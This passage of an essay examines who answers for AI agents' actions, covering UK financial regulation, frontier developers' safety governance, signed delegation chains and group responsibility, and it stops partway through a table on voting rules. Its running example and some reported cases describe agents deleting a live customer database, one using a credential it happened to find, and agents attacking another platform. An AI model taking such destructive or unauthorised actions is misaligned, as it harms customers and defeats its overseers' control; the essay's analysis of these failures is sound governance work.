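Putting two reviewers in separate departments does not by itself lower ρ. They will tend to fail together if they read the same model-written summary, if both will be blamed for a late launch, or if both trust the supplier. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports on a survey that the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority published in October 2026. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated highly material, and for those systems, 81% of respondents relied on vendor assurance and contractual arrangements. Some of these firms may also test the systems themselves. But where a business head and a risk officer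 both just accept the vendor's assurance, the firm's only check is the vendor's own.

### Senior managers with their names on file

The most complete working model of named ownership is the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry. It followed a 2013 complaint by the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards that senior bankers had avoided blame for failures under their supervision by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

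*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI that the FCA's board commissioned, describes how the regime works. A firm assigns each key area of its business to a senior manager and asks the FCA to approve that person. A Statement of Responsibilities sets out what the manager is responsible for. The manager must then take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches of the rules in that area. This is a standard of conduct, so a breach doesn't by itself show that the manager failed. The regulator has to look at what the manager knew and did beforehand.

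Banks and the larger firms also keep a management responsibilities map, which shows how the individual statements fit together and should leave no gap between them. According to *PS26/6*, a note by the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars, the regime also has a catch-all role, SMF18, which covers any area, activity or function that the firm has not allocated to another approved senior manager. A forgotten activity therefore still needs an owner, whereas a responsibility matrix covers only the activities someone remembered to add.

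Regulators have not created a senior manager role for AI, so a firm has to assign its AI systems to existing roles. If the cloud company were a bank, its chief operations officer's statement of responsibilities might cover the repair agents. After the deletion, the FCA would ask her how she had satisfied herself that the permissions were safe, who monitored the agents and how an alarm would have reached someone. She could answer these questions well even if she had not known that the database existed.

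It is less clear how much a manager must do to have taken reasonable steps over an AI system. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the House of Commons Treasury Committee wanted the FCA to publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of 2026, including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers. On 19 October the FCA published examples of good and poor practice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes them as 20 short case studies that are illustrative and create no new requirements. Firms must still judge for themselves what is proportionate. This lets the FCA treat a chatbot differently from an agent that moves money, but a senior manager still can't tell from the examples how much testing would protect her.

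The examples do show what the FCA looks for. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes firms that deployed AI tools before setting up governance and had no clear route for escalating problems or challenging decisions when risks emerged. Adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* describes a firm that did better by setting up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses before deployment. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to explain who oversees their models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them. The cloud company also needs to name both people, since the engineer it calls at 3 a.m. is not the head of infrastructure.

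### Where the regime comes under strain

Mills judges the regime against five roles for a person. The person may use AI as a tool, work alongside it, decide on its recommendations, authorise actions it has prepared, or only observe while it acts within set limits. He thinks the regime works well for the first three. Oversight is harder when the person only authorises actions, and he expects meaningful human control to be hard to demonstrate when the person only observes. He told Health & Protection, a trade publication, that the regime was designed for decisions that people make and other people approve.

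Mills's review is not quite consistent about what goes wrong. Its summary table lists accountability as still clear, though harder to exercise, even when a person only observes. In the text, he warns that the regulator may be unable to identify a de facto responsible party. These could both be true if the firm's records always name someone, but that person no longer has much influence over what the system does. The regulator would then still have someone to question, but would learn less from the answers. Mills notes that better assurance tools or less opaque future models could ease the problem.

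British finance has hardly tested this regime so far. In the October survey, 80% of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and execute. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. The lack of any visible failure over AI is therefore little evidence of how the regime would handle 1,000 agents working through the night.

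Cyberattacks may be an early test of named ownership. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) describes attacks in which AI agents harvest credentials and try them across many systems in parallel. To contain such an attack, a firm may have to revoke its own credentials or take systems offline, which can interrupt services that customers depend on and create further regulatory problems. In November the FCA, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England began consulting on guidance that would shape how supervisors judge whether senior managers took reasonable steps in such cases. A manager who waits for an attack before deciding which services to take offline has probably waited too long, and much of what she will answer for is whether she had already given someone the authority to shut them down.

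Simmons & Simmons' bulletin *SMCR+ View* (2026) reports that changes in April 2026 mostly made the Senior Managers and Certification Regime more flexible for firms. Legal 500 reports that four UK regulators issued a joint statement in October on agents that act for consumers, which said that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

### When every owner's record is clean

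Naming an owner for each agent leaves open who owns what the agents do together. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues, who work at Santander's AI lab, give a small mathematical example. Each of a bank's credit agents scores an applicant as

score = estimated creditworthiness − λ × s,

where s is the uncertainty in the applicant's data and λ is the weight the agent gives to uncertainty. People with short credit histories have a larger s. In the simulation s is 0.65 for them and 0.30 for everyone else, so an agent with λ = 0.3 deducts 0.195 from their scores and 0.09 from other people's. At λ = 1 the deductions are 0.65 and 0.30. Each agent's owner checks that applicants with equal scores receive equal treatment, and every agent passes every time. Yet the bank approves fewer people with short histories even though both groups are equally creditworthy.

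The simulation had 200 such agents. Over 400 steps, the gap between the two groups' approval rates grew from 5 percentage points to 41, even though no check failed. The researchers then added a monitor for the whole group of agents. Whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the agents and applied a correction. The gap stayed at about 5.2 points.

These numbers show that the failure is possible but give little evidence of how often it happens. The simulation nearly always nudges λ upwards, so the gap was bound to widen. The monitor also measures the gap directly, without the delays and doubtful data of a real bank. The example also depends on a weak local check. Anyone who compared approval rates by group for a single agent would have found the problem without looking at the other 199. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues accept that the example is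 mainly a case of unequal data quality and a shared signal, not proof that groups of agents develop new failures.

Their category of permissions that are valid separately but not together is a better argument for group ownership. At the cloud company, one owner might let an agent read configuration files, some of which contain credentials, and another might let a second agent run commands with whatever credentials it receives. Each permission could pass review, but together they allow a deletion that neither owner approved, so someone has to be answerable for the combination.

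Their architecture, ARIA, assigns this work to particular functions in the bank, with internal audit checking all of them:

| Task | Accountable | Does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Set policy and match it to each country's law | Board and senior management | Responsible-AI, compliance, legal and business-risk staff |
| Compare the agents' combined behaviour with what the bank expected | Chief risk officer or risk committee | The business's monitoring staff |
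| Decide what each agent may do | Business | Business |
| Detect drift and restrict agents | Business and risk control | Platform and control teams |
| Revise policy after incidents and tests | Risk committee | The business's control staff or the policy owner |
| Keep human overseers competent | Senior managers and the training department | The same |

An agent gains authority only through formal, time-limited, reversible human approval, but it can lose that authority immediately when a monitor detects drift. This is sensible because a mistaken suspension usually does less harm than a mistaken deletion, though the bank would have to watch for agents that customers depend on.

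ARIA compares actual with expected behaviour using a statistic called M₂. It equals 1 when the agents' mix of decisions matches the bank's reference model and 0 when the two have nothing in common (formally, it is 1 minus the ratio of their Jensen–Shannon divergence to the logarithm of 2). In a simulation, M₂ gave warning a median of 65 steps before a violation became observable, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. But the researchers had constructed the drift so that permitted actions shifted first, which allowed M₂ to detect it earlier. M₂ might detect a rise in deletions at the cloud company from 2% to 6% of actions over a month, but it would give no warning of a single agent that deletes one database in nine seconds.

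ARIA's assignments don't fully follow the principle behind them. Two functions share accountability for restricting agents, and one of them, risk control, belongs to the line that is supposed to oversee those restrictions, so it would be checking a decision that was partly its own. The table also assigns most tasks to departments or committees, although under the paper's principle each should lead back to a named human role.

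De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues rely on monitoring and revision rather than trying to prove in advance that every outcome has an owner. They cite a result by Junli Jiang and Pavel Naumov that checking a sequence of collective decisions for responsibility gaps is Π₃-complete. In practice, this means no known method would finish on a large system in the worst case. They claim no evidence from real operations, and they acknowledge that a bank evaluating its own governance has an incentive to find that it works. A bank could also produce all the documents without putting them into practice.

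### What frontier developers have promised

The developers of the most capable models have no equivalent of the Senior Managers Regime. The closest European equivalent is a commitment in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories agree to define who is responsible for managing severe, large-scale risks from their models at every level of the company. They must allocate four tasks, which resemble the lines of defence used in banking: overseeing how the company handles these risks, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board or another independent body that the work is adequate.

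The Code is voluntary, but the duties behind it in the EU AI Act are binding, so a provider that doesn't sign must show compliance another way. The commitment requires signatories to allocate tasks, but it doesn't create a public register of individuals approved by a regulator.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, has less legal force. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported that month in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development". NDTV Profit reported in September 2026 that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding". The controls, auditor and committee are the right parts for a second check, but a company could dismiss an inconvenient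 auditor without breaking any law.

Embedded outside evaluators are also only a promise so far. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed his company to hosting third-party evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported in September. Evaluators inside a developer could see evidence that an annual auditor would miss. But they might come to share the staff's assumptions, which would raise ρ, and they would need to be able to report their findings to someone who can stop a run. An evaluator who can only advise an executive whose model is behind schedule is in roughly the same position as the risk officer in the "consulted" column.

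### Who decides inside the developers

Developers' published frameworks cover release in more detail than training. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides whether to accept the remaining risk and release the model. The decision therefore has a clear owner, and the board, which oversees the process through its Safety and Security Committee, can reverse it. The advisory group is less independent than the board because the company's leadership appoints it. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, so these arrangements may change.

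Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer jointly determined whether a model had reached a dangerous capability and whether the safeguards were sufficient. The officer also approved training and release decisions on that basis and reported breaches of the policy to the board. This design gives safety a named owner, but that owner decides jointly with the executive he might need to restrain. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy around published risk reports and safety roadmaps. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, a commitment that employees could have cited when arguing to halt a run.

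The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. When a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, a corporate governance body must find its safety case adequate before the company releases it. An outsider can tell that a committee decides, but not which member would have to explain a bad decision.

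All three therefore place a decision-maker at release. But a model can acquire a dangerous capability during training, weeks before anyone considers releasing it, and the developer may already be using it internally. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce safety cases before frontier training runs may continue. The proposal is not binding, but it would add a recorded decision to training, the stage that most lacks one. Someone would have to write the safety case and someone else accept it, probably more than once in a long run, because evidence about last month's version of the model may not hold for this month's. The checks would have to be counted as they were for the two reviewers. If the same executive commissions the safety case, accepts it and needs the model by spring, the safety case has had only one check.

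### Do agents need a new kind of management?

The 2026 framework for agents from Singapore's IMDA applies the named-owner approach to ordinary deployers. It asks organisations to divide responsibility among the leaders who set goals and limits for the agents, the product teams that design and test them, the security staff, and the people who use them. It also expects deployers to settle in their contracts what the model's provider and other suppliers are responsible for. Somebody at the cloud company would then have had to ask whether instant deletion like Railway's was the supplier's responsibility or the company's own. The framework is guidance and has no legal force.

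Not everyone thinks companies need frameworks of this sort. *Agentic AI at Scale*, which MIT Sloan Management Review wrote with Boston Consulting Group, reports that 69% of its panel of academics and practitioners agreed or strongly agreed that holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches, while 25% disagreed.

The majority cited the systems' autonomy, speed and opacity. Jai Ganesh of Harman International pointed out that a manager can leave much unsaid with human staff, because both use judgement about what is allowed. An AI agent needs explicit rules about which decisions it may make, which data it may use and how unsure it must be before it escalates, and those thresholds are difficult to get right. Shelley McKinley of GitHub said that companies had not built today's workflows for such speed and scale, and would need to redesign their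 processes to trace decisions and intervene in them.

Ben Dias of the airline group IAG replied that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and still answer for the results by setting boundaries and monitoring outcomes. He regards an agent as a new type of team member. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai thought that calls for new oversight models were often a way to avoid naming one accountable person: "True governance starts with a name, not a framework." Others in the minority objected to the wording, since software can't be accountable for anything.

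The percentages show what a selected group thought in 2025, and the statement put to them combined two questions. There is little disagreement about who should answer when a company's agent fails, because hardly anyone on the panel proposed excusing the company. The dispute is over whether an owner can do the job with existing management methods, and here Ganesh has the stronger argument. A newly hired engineer who found a live customer database at 3 a.m. would probably ask someone before deleting it, even if no rule required her to, but the agent at PocketOS did not ask. Shah's comparisons with nuclear power, aviation and algorithmic trading also weaken his case. Those industries have named people in charge, but each also spent years building specialised controls so that those people could carry out their responsibilities.

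## A signed record of who delegated what to whom

The head of infrastructure can be responsible for the cloud company's agents, but his authority doesn't extend beyond the company's systems. Suppose one of his agents hires a storage contractor's agent to finish a repair, and that agent calls a tool from a third firm. No responsibility matrix covers all three firms, and nobody could draw one up in time, because the agents may pick their partners during the task and never work together again. People who want a signed record of delegation conclude that the permission itself should include the name of whoever granted it. A storage service could then check which person or firm a delete command traces back to, and whether that party allowed it, before carrying it out.

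Each delegation would add a signature, so the record would stay accurate however often the agents changed whom they worked with. The service could also refuse any command without a valid chain of signatures. This would block unauthorised actions when they were attempted, whereas a chart of roles only helps investigators afterwards to look for whoever was responsible.

### An identity that leads back to someone

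Each agent first needs an identity. According to the survey *AI Identity* (2026), standards bodies mostly treat agents as workloads (running pieces of software), not as users. Under one standard, SPIFFE, an agent receives a certificate that names it within its organisation's domain. Nobody can recognise an agent by its behaviour, because it may act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

Assigning responsibility for an AI agent's actions requires knowing who answers for the agent, as well as which software acted. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use the term *identity binding* for authenticating a person or company and linking that identity to an agent or its actions, much as a number plate and a registry link a car to a driver. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release it only for purposes such as legal action. Chan and colleagues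 suggest that each agent should have at least one human who can answer for it. They accept that a manager who reviews the agent's work, or the corporation that employs its user, may also bear some of the responsibility.

A stolen key would defeat a simple signed delegation record, because holding a key doesn't prove who is operating an agent or what code it runs. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that identifies the operator through biometrics and uses cryptographic proofs to establish which program ran. The prototype could expose an impostor, but it wouldn't catch a bad decision by the genuine agent.

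*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for any outside service to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific human user, and that it has permission for what it is trying to do. The proposal would extend OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people log in to one service with an account from another and give apps access to their calendars. The user would issue a signed credential that sets out the agent's permissions and limitations.

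One of their examples shows why an agent's credentials should state its limitations. A doctor's agent, which can only read text, logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal gives the agent a specialist's video assessment. The agent can't process the video, so it makes a diagnosis without it and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credentials had said that the agent could only read text, the portal could have asked for a person to review the video.

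### Permissions that shrink at each hand-over

Software proves its permissions by presenting a token, a string of data that a service can check. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for delegation between agents, explains that the usual kind, the JSON Web Token, works badly for this because nobody can alter it once its issuer has signed it. An agent that wants help has to pass on the whole token, including permissions its helper doesn't need. An extension of OAuth lets the agent exchange the token for a narrower one, but the agent has to go back to a server to do it.

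CAPMAS uses macaroons instead, which any holder can narrow without contacting anyone. The holder adds a restriction and computes a new signature from the old one:

new signature = HMAC(old signature, "volume = 7f3a").

HMAC is a keyed hash, a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The next agent receives the new signature but not the old one, so it can add restrictions but can't remove the one already there. The service holds the original key, so it can check the signature by repeating the calculation and comparing the results.

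This protects the restriction but doesn't identify who added it, since any holder of the token could have done so. To assign responsibility, a record therefore needs a signature from a known party at every hand-over, as *AgentCap* (2026) requires. Such signatures add overhead. The CAPMAS designers rejected Biscuits, a type of token that supports public-key verification, partly because the cryptography takes more computation and the tokens are larger.

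Recording a chain of delegation doesn't limit the permissions passed along it, either. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can already list every party that acted for another and restrict who may do so, but doesn't itself reduce the permissions at each step. The list could be complete and the last agent on it could still have permission to delete everything. A grantor can also limit how many times a permission is passed on. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), which treats delegation as a contractual relation between a person and an agent, includes an optional cap for this.

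### The chain for the deleted database

With such a system, the deletion at 3 a.m. might have left the record below. Agent A passed on the task and agent B deleted the data.

| Step | From | To | Permission | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant 1 | Head of infrastructure, for the cloud company | Agent A | Read, resize and delete storage | Cluster 4 only; expires at 6:00; A may delegate once |
| Grant 2 | Agent A | Agent B | Delete storage | Only volumes listed in repair ticket 812; expires at 3:15; B may not delegate |
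| Action | Agent B | Storage service | Delete volume 7f3a | Logged at 3:04 with a reference to grant 2 |

*SentinelAgent* (2026), a design for American federal agencies, sets three conditions for a chain like this. The chain must start with a human user, each later grant must come from the recipient of the previous one, and each must contain a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the grant before it. The hash prevents anyone from substituting a different grant 1 unnoticed after the deletion.

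Before it deletes anything, the storage service works backwards through the chain. Under AgentCap's rules, it checks A's signature on grant 2, confirms that grant 2 allows nothing beyond grant 1, makes sure that nobody has revoked either grant, and then checks the signature at the top. It repeats these checks for every request, because a grant that was valid a minute ago may not be valid now. In AgentCap, the top signature belongs to a policy engine, the software that issues permissions under the company's rules, so the company would still have to record which person approved those rules.

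If ticket 812 doesn't list volume 7f3a, the service refuses the command and the log shows that B overstepped. If the ticket does list it, the deletion goes ahead. Investigators can then see that the head of infrastructure authorized A to delete storage and to delegate the job, and that A chose the ticket. They couldn't have learned either fact from a log of B's call alone.

The head of infrastructure could stop both agents by revoking grant 1, since grant 2 depends on it. But someone would have to alert him first, and revoking the grant wouldn't restore any lost data. SentinelAgent's tokens identify the two parties to each grant but have no field for who to call at night. The company would have to add one or record its escalation path elsewhere.

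The service also checks only one chain at a time. Suppose grant 1 let A delete up to ten volumes and delegate to several agents, and A gave five agents the same ten-volume limit. No grant would be wider than its parent, but together the five agents could delete 50 volumes. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the same problem with money. A spending ceiling in a token doesn't keep a running balance, so a shared system has to keep count. The researchers at Santander worried about permissions that are harmless separately but harmful together, and these combinations need their own check for the same reason.

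All of this depends on the service at the end of the chain. A signed chain would have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used a token it had found, only if Railway had refused commands that lacked such a chain. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, makes verified authorisation the central rule of a conceptual model for large companies. Goujon states that the rule assumes that a correctly working checkpoint stands on every path by which an agent can act, that the keys are intact, and that the act that takes place is the one the checkpoint verified. The first condition fails if even one old token still works.

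### Google DeepMind's account of delegation

In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (February 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind give the fullest account of how responsibility would pass along such a chain. Their paper makes a proposal but does not test it. They treat delegation as transferring authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work, and they want the parties to agree on the terms before the work begins.

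The starting rule is *contract-first decomposition*: an agent may delegate a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely. If the outcome is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent breaks the task into smaller pieces until each one matches an available check, such as a software test or a formal proof. For example, "Make the storage healthy again" would have to be broken into tasks such as "Copy these files to a new volume and show that the copies match." The parties also agree on their roles, resource limits, how often to report progress and the penalties for breach.

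This is a good practice for most repairs, but it could still allow the deletion, because anyone can verify that volume 7f3a no longer exists. To protect the customer, the person or agent writing the contract would have to think to require evidence, before the deletion, that nobody depended on the volume.

When the work is done, evidence of it passes back up the chain by *attestation*, a signed statement by one party about what it or its delegate did. Suppose the cloud company's agent A hires a contractor's agent B, which gives part of the job to agent C from a third firm. B checks C's work and signs a report, which might record that C finished the sub-task with a quality score of 0.87 and used five GPU-hours. B sends this report to A along with its own work. A then verifies B's work directly and uses the attestation to verify that B checked C's. A doesn't monitor C and may not be able to,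 since B might not want to reveal its supplier to A. A therefore has to trust B's checking, and Tomašev and colleagues propose that a third party certify it.

Liability follows the same route. If C's failure causes A a loss, A holds B liable under their agreement, and B seeks recourse from C under theirs. B can't avoid liability by blaming its subcontractor. Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents post a financial stake before starting, which they could lose if someone successfully challenged their work.

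The scheme resembles ordinary subcontracting, and it gives each client one party to pursue. But as Chan and colleagues note, AI agents are not legal entities, so the firms behind A, B and C would have to make these agreements and put up any stake themselves. In the original case, the cloud company owned both agents, so it would have had a claim only against itself, and the chain would have been useful mainly for finding out which team to question.

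Users also can't reasonably audit an agent several hand-overs down a long chain. Tomašev and colleagues propose *liability firebreaks*, points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority. They want stricter firebreaks for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database. At the cloud company, A would reach a firebreak before it gave B the job. If A stopped to ask, the company would be back to an approval gate, though only at this point. A could accept liability only if its owner had agreed in advance to cover the loss. The company may find it acceptable to pay for a lost database, but the customer could still be left without the data.

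Negotiating, signing and checking add overhead, so the proposal includes a *complexity floor*. Tasks below it, which are short, fairly certain to succeed and of little consequence, may skip the procedure because the overhead could exceed what the task is worth. For example, a task that saves two cents should not be delegated through a procedure that costs five.

The difficulty is that somebody has to classify the task first. A delete command is short, and B may have been quite sure that the volume was unused, so only the consequences of the deletion would have kept it above the floor, and the agents had misjudged those consequences. The company would do better to put every delete command above the floor by rule than to let agents decide case by case. When a task falls below the floor and leaves no signed record, whoever set the floor is the obvious party to hold responsible.

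### How much responsibility passes down the chain

South and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, mainly want to establish who stands behind an agent, whereas the DeepMind proposal by Tomašev and colleagues also specifies what the parties owe one another. South and colleagues link the agent to a human user. Chan and colleagues would also allow a link to a corporation, or to another party that takes on some of the responsibility, such as an insurer. Chan and colleagues also note that an agent's ID is useful only if other parties recognise it, while a way of undoing an agent's actions helps even if hardly anyone else has one. A company that can afford only one should probably start with a way of undoing actions.

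Sun (2026), in *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)*, takes a different approach and tries to calculate each agent's share of the responsibility. At each hand-over, a number α between 0 and 1 represents the fraction of decision authority that passes on. At 0 the agent only recommends, and at 1 it acts without review. A neural network would learn to put more weight on safety when the risk rises, which should push α down. In a chain of k agents, the share of agent j is

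w_j = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_j × (1 − α_{j+1}),

and the last agent's share is w_k = α₁ × α₂ × … × α_k.

Suppose the head of infrastructure starts the chain, α₁ is 0.9 for agent A and α₂ is 0.8 for agent B. A's share is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and B's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. These add up to 0.90, although Sun claims to prove that the shares always add up to 1. In general they add up to α₁, because the formula leaves out the party that started the chain. Adding a share of 1 − α₁ for that party would bring the total to 1. The omission is still awkward, because investigators will usually want to question that party first.

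Sun also derives a ceiling on any one agent's share, 1 − (1 − ᾱ)^k, where ᾱ is the largest α in the chain. For A and B the ceiling is 1 − 0.1² = 0.99, and for five agents with the same ᾱ it would be 0.99999. The ceiling is correct but of little use to an investigator. No share can exceed the total, so neither A nor B could have had more than 0.90 anyway.

A more serious problem is that when α is 1 at every step, the last agent has all the responsibility and the person who set it to work has none. The formula usefully tracks who held the decision, but it can't determine who must answer for it. Under the DeepMind proposal, B remains accountable for the whole task it accepted, however much it gave to C. This rule is better because Sun's would let a company reduce its share of responsibility just by delegating more.

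Sun's other two results are theorems about the learning method. The first states that putting more weight on safety never makes the resulting policy less safe, but one of its assumptions is that more weight on safety never increases the safety loss, which is nearly the same claim. The second shows that training converges quickly if the objective has a convenient mathematical shape (strong convexity), which Sun concedes may not hold for deep neural networks. The first version of the paper, from April 2026, plans experiments in medicine, finance and education but reports no results. It also wrongly describes *Intelligent AI Delegation* as a comprehensive empirical study. Neither proposal yet has evidence from use.

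### What companies and standards bodies have built

Some products include parts of this mechanism. Microsoft has introduced human sponsors for agent identities in Entra, its identity service for organisations. If an agent misbehaves, the cloud company can look up its sponsor, much as it would look up the named owner in a responsibility matrix. But the sponsor's name doesn't show who allowed the agent to carry out a particular task, so the company would still need the chain of grants.

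Payment protocols come closer to a full signed grant. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which records a user's authorisation in a signed mandate, tied by a hash to the transaction's contents, and returns receipts. A protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out, and one from Visa authenticates agents to merchants. Other researchers have proposed an addition to AP2 that would let an agent use each mandate only once, so that nobody can replay it.

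A mandate limits how much the user can lose and leaves evidence of what she intended. But according to Tomašev and colleagues, AP2 cannot verify the quality of the work an agent pays for, hold the money until the work passes a check, or recover it afterwards. Payments are also an unusually easy case for signing, because a buyer who sees the price, seller and goods can predict most of what will follow from her signature, whereas someone shown only a delete command cannot.

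*Provable Authority* describes a design that keeps the running balance tokens lack. It looks up an agent's authority in the same company record that governs human delegates, and reserves the amount against the agent's total limit before the transaction can proceed. This would prevent five agents sharing one budget from each spending all of it.

Common standards are at an earlier stage. Besides NIST's initiative on agents, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is working on agent identity. Existing agent protocols have gaps. Tomašev and colleagues report that the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, gives callers full use of a tool and has no built-in way to limit them to read-only access. Agent2Agent, which agents use to exchange tasks, has no standard place to attach a chain of signatures.

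Two Internet-Drafts, documents that people submit to the internet's main standards body for discussion, address parts of this problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* describes one that would carry information about the user and the acting agent through a series of calls. *InterSAGE* (2026) describes the other, which records the human source of a delegation in a chain of signatures. Many drafts never become standards. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that recent proposals agree on preserving the chain, narrowing it at each step, tying it to a task and keeping evidence for auditors. It advises readers to treat this agreement as an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a settled consensus.

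### What a signature proves

The main objection to this view is that a valid signature proves someone gave permission, but not that anyone understood what would follow. The head of infrastructure may have signed grant 1 in a batch of forty without knowing that cluster 4 held live customer data. Every signature would be valid, but nobody would have had the understanding that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require for meaningful control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* describes the result of such a chain as "authenticated but semantically detached from the original authorization". The head of infrastructure authorised repairs, but a series of individually permitted steps led to the loss of a database.

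Attestations could make the record look even better. After B deletes the volume and reports success, A would confirm that the volume is gone and sign a statement that B completed the task as specified.

Supporters can reply that people can sign goals and limits too. In SentinelAgent, each token contains a written statement of intent, a numerical representation of that statement, and a set of policy constraints, all under the same signature as the permission. The head of infrastructure could sign "restore failed storage without losing customer data". An investigator could then judge the deletion against that goal, and A couldn't plausibly claim that he had asked for it.

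This is a real improvement for the investigation afterwards, but I'd expect less from it at 3 a.m.

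## The organisation answers, whoever decided

The customer that lost the database wants its data or its money back and has little use for a chain of signatures. Its only contract is with the cloud company. People who would hold the organisation responsible think that contract should be enough. In their view, the company should answer for the results, whoever made the mistake, because it set up the agents, profits from them and can change or stop them. If the company wants to know which engineer or supplier was at fault, it can find out at its own expense, and it is better placed to do so than the customer because it holds the logs and employs most of the people involved.

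On this view, the company answers for the harm whoever made the decision, so it bears the loss when a log is missing. The customer would bear that loss if they had to identify the person who approved the deletion, owned the system or signed the grant.

*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) uses an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit to show what can happen when an organisation is not itself held responsible. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found very bad safety standards throughout the operating company, Townsend Thoresen. But the law required a liable individual, and nobody was held legally responsible to a degree that matched the harm.

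### Can a company deserve blame?

A law can make a company pay without settling whether a company can deserve blame. List, who developed his account of group agency with Pettit, thinks some companies can. He sets three conditions for a company to be fit to be held responsible: it must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and act on them, have reasonable access to the information those judgements require, and control its own choices. A company with a working release committee, access to test results and the power to delay a launch could meet all three. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show that they meet these conditions before receiving a licence.

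Anthony Quinton, another philosopher, thought talk of a group's beliefs was only an indirect way of describing its members' beliefs. List replies that social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents with beliefs and aims, which is some reason to think they are agents. This reason is fairly weak, since economists can need a simplification that is not literally true.

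Responsibility gaps are undesirable, but List also argues that this doesn't make a group responsible whenever no individual is. If an unforeseeable crush injures pedestrians in a town centre, and neither they nor the police nor the council did anything wrong, then nobody is responsible. The crowd itself is too loosely connected to be responsible as a group.

### Three officers and one release

A better argument for holding the company responsible comes from how groups combine their members' judgements. Suppose a provider releases a model only if it meets conditions on security, evaluation and law. Three officers vote on each condition, and the majority decides.

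| | Security met? | Evaluation met? | Legal conditions met? | Would this officer release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Officer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Officer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the provider releases the model, although every officer would have refused. If the model then causes harm, each officer can truthfully say she thought it should not have been released. List describes the same voting pattern in a court of three judges, an example that goes back to the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager.

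Pettit concludes that no individual is responsible for such a decision. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, define a *responsibility void* as a situation in which several people's actions lead to an outcome that none of them is responsible for. Such a void resembles Matthias's responsibility gap, but it comes from the way people combine their decisions and would arise even if the model were perfectly predictable.

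Braham and van Hees deny that this vote creates a responsibility void. On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she contributed to causing it and had a reasonable alternative that made her contribution less likely. Any officer could have voted "no" on all three conditions. Each cast two decisive votes, because a condition that passes two to one fails if either supporter switches her vote. Pettit's conclusion holds only if voting against one's honest opinion was not a reasonable option.

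For a release committee, Pettit's assumption is sensible. If officer A reported a security failure that she didn't believe in, engineers would waste time looking for it, and a regulator who later read the minutes would be misled. But if the rules let her say "I think each of you is wrong about something, and I object to the release", she could have tried to stop the release without misreporting anything, and she is partly responsible if she kept quiet. The void is convincing only where the procedure gives the officers no such opportunity.

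### Would another voting rule help?

The provider could replace the rule. With the same votes, the alternatives work out as follows.

| Rule | Result | Who would answer for a release under this rule |
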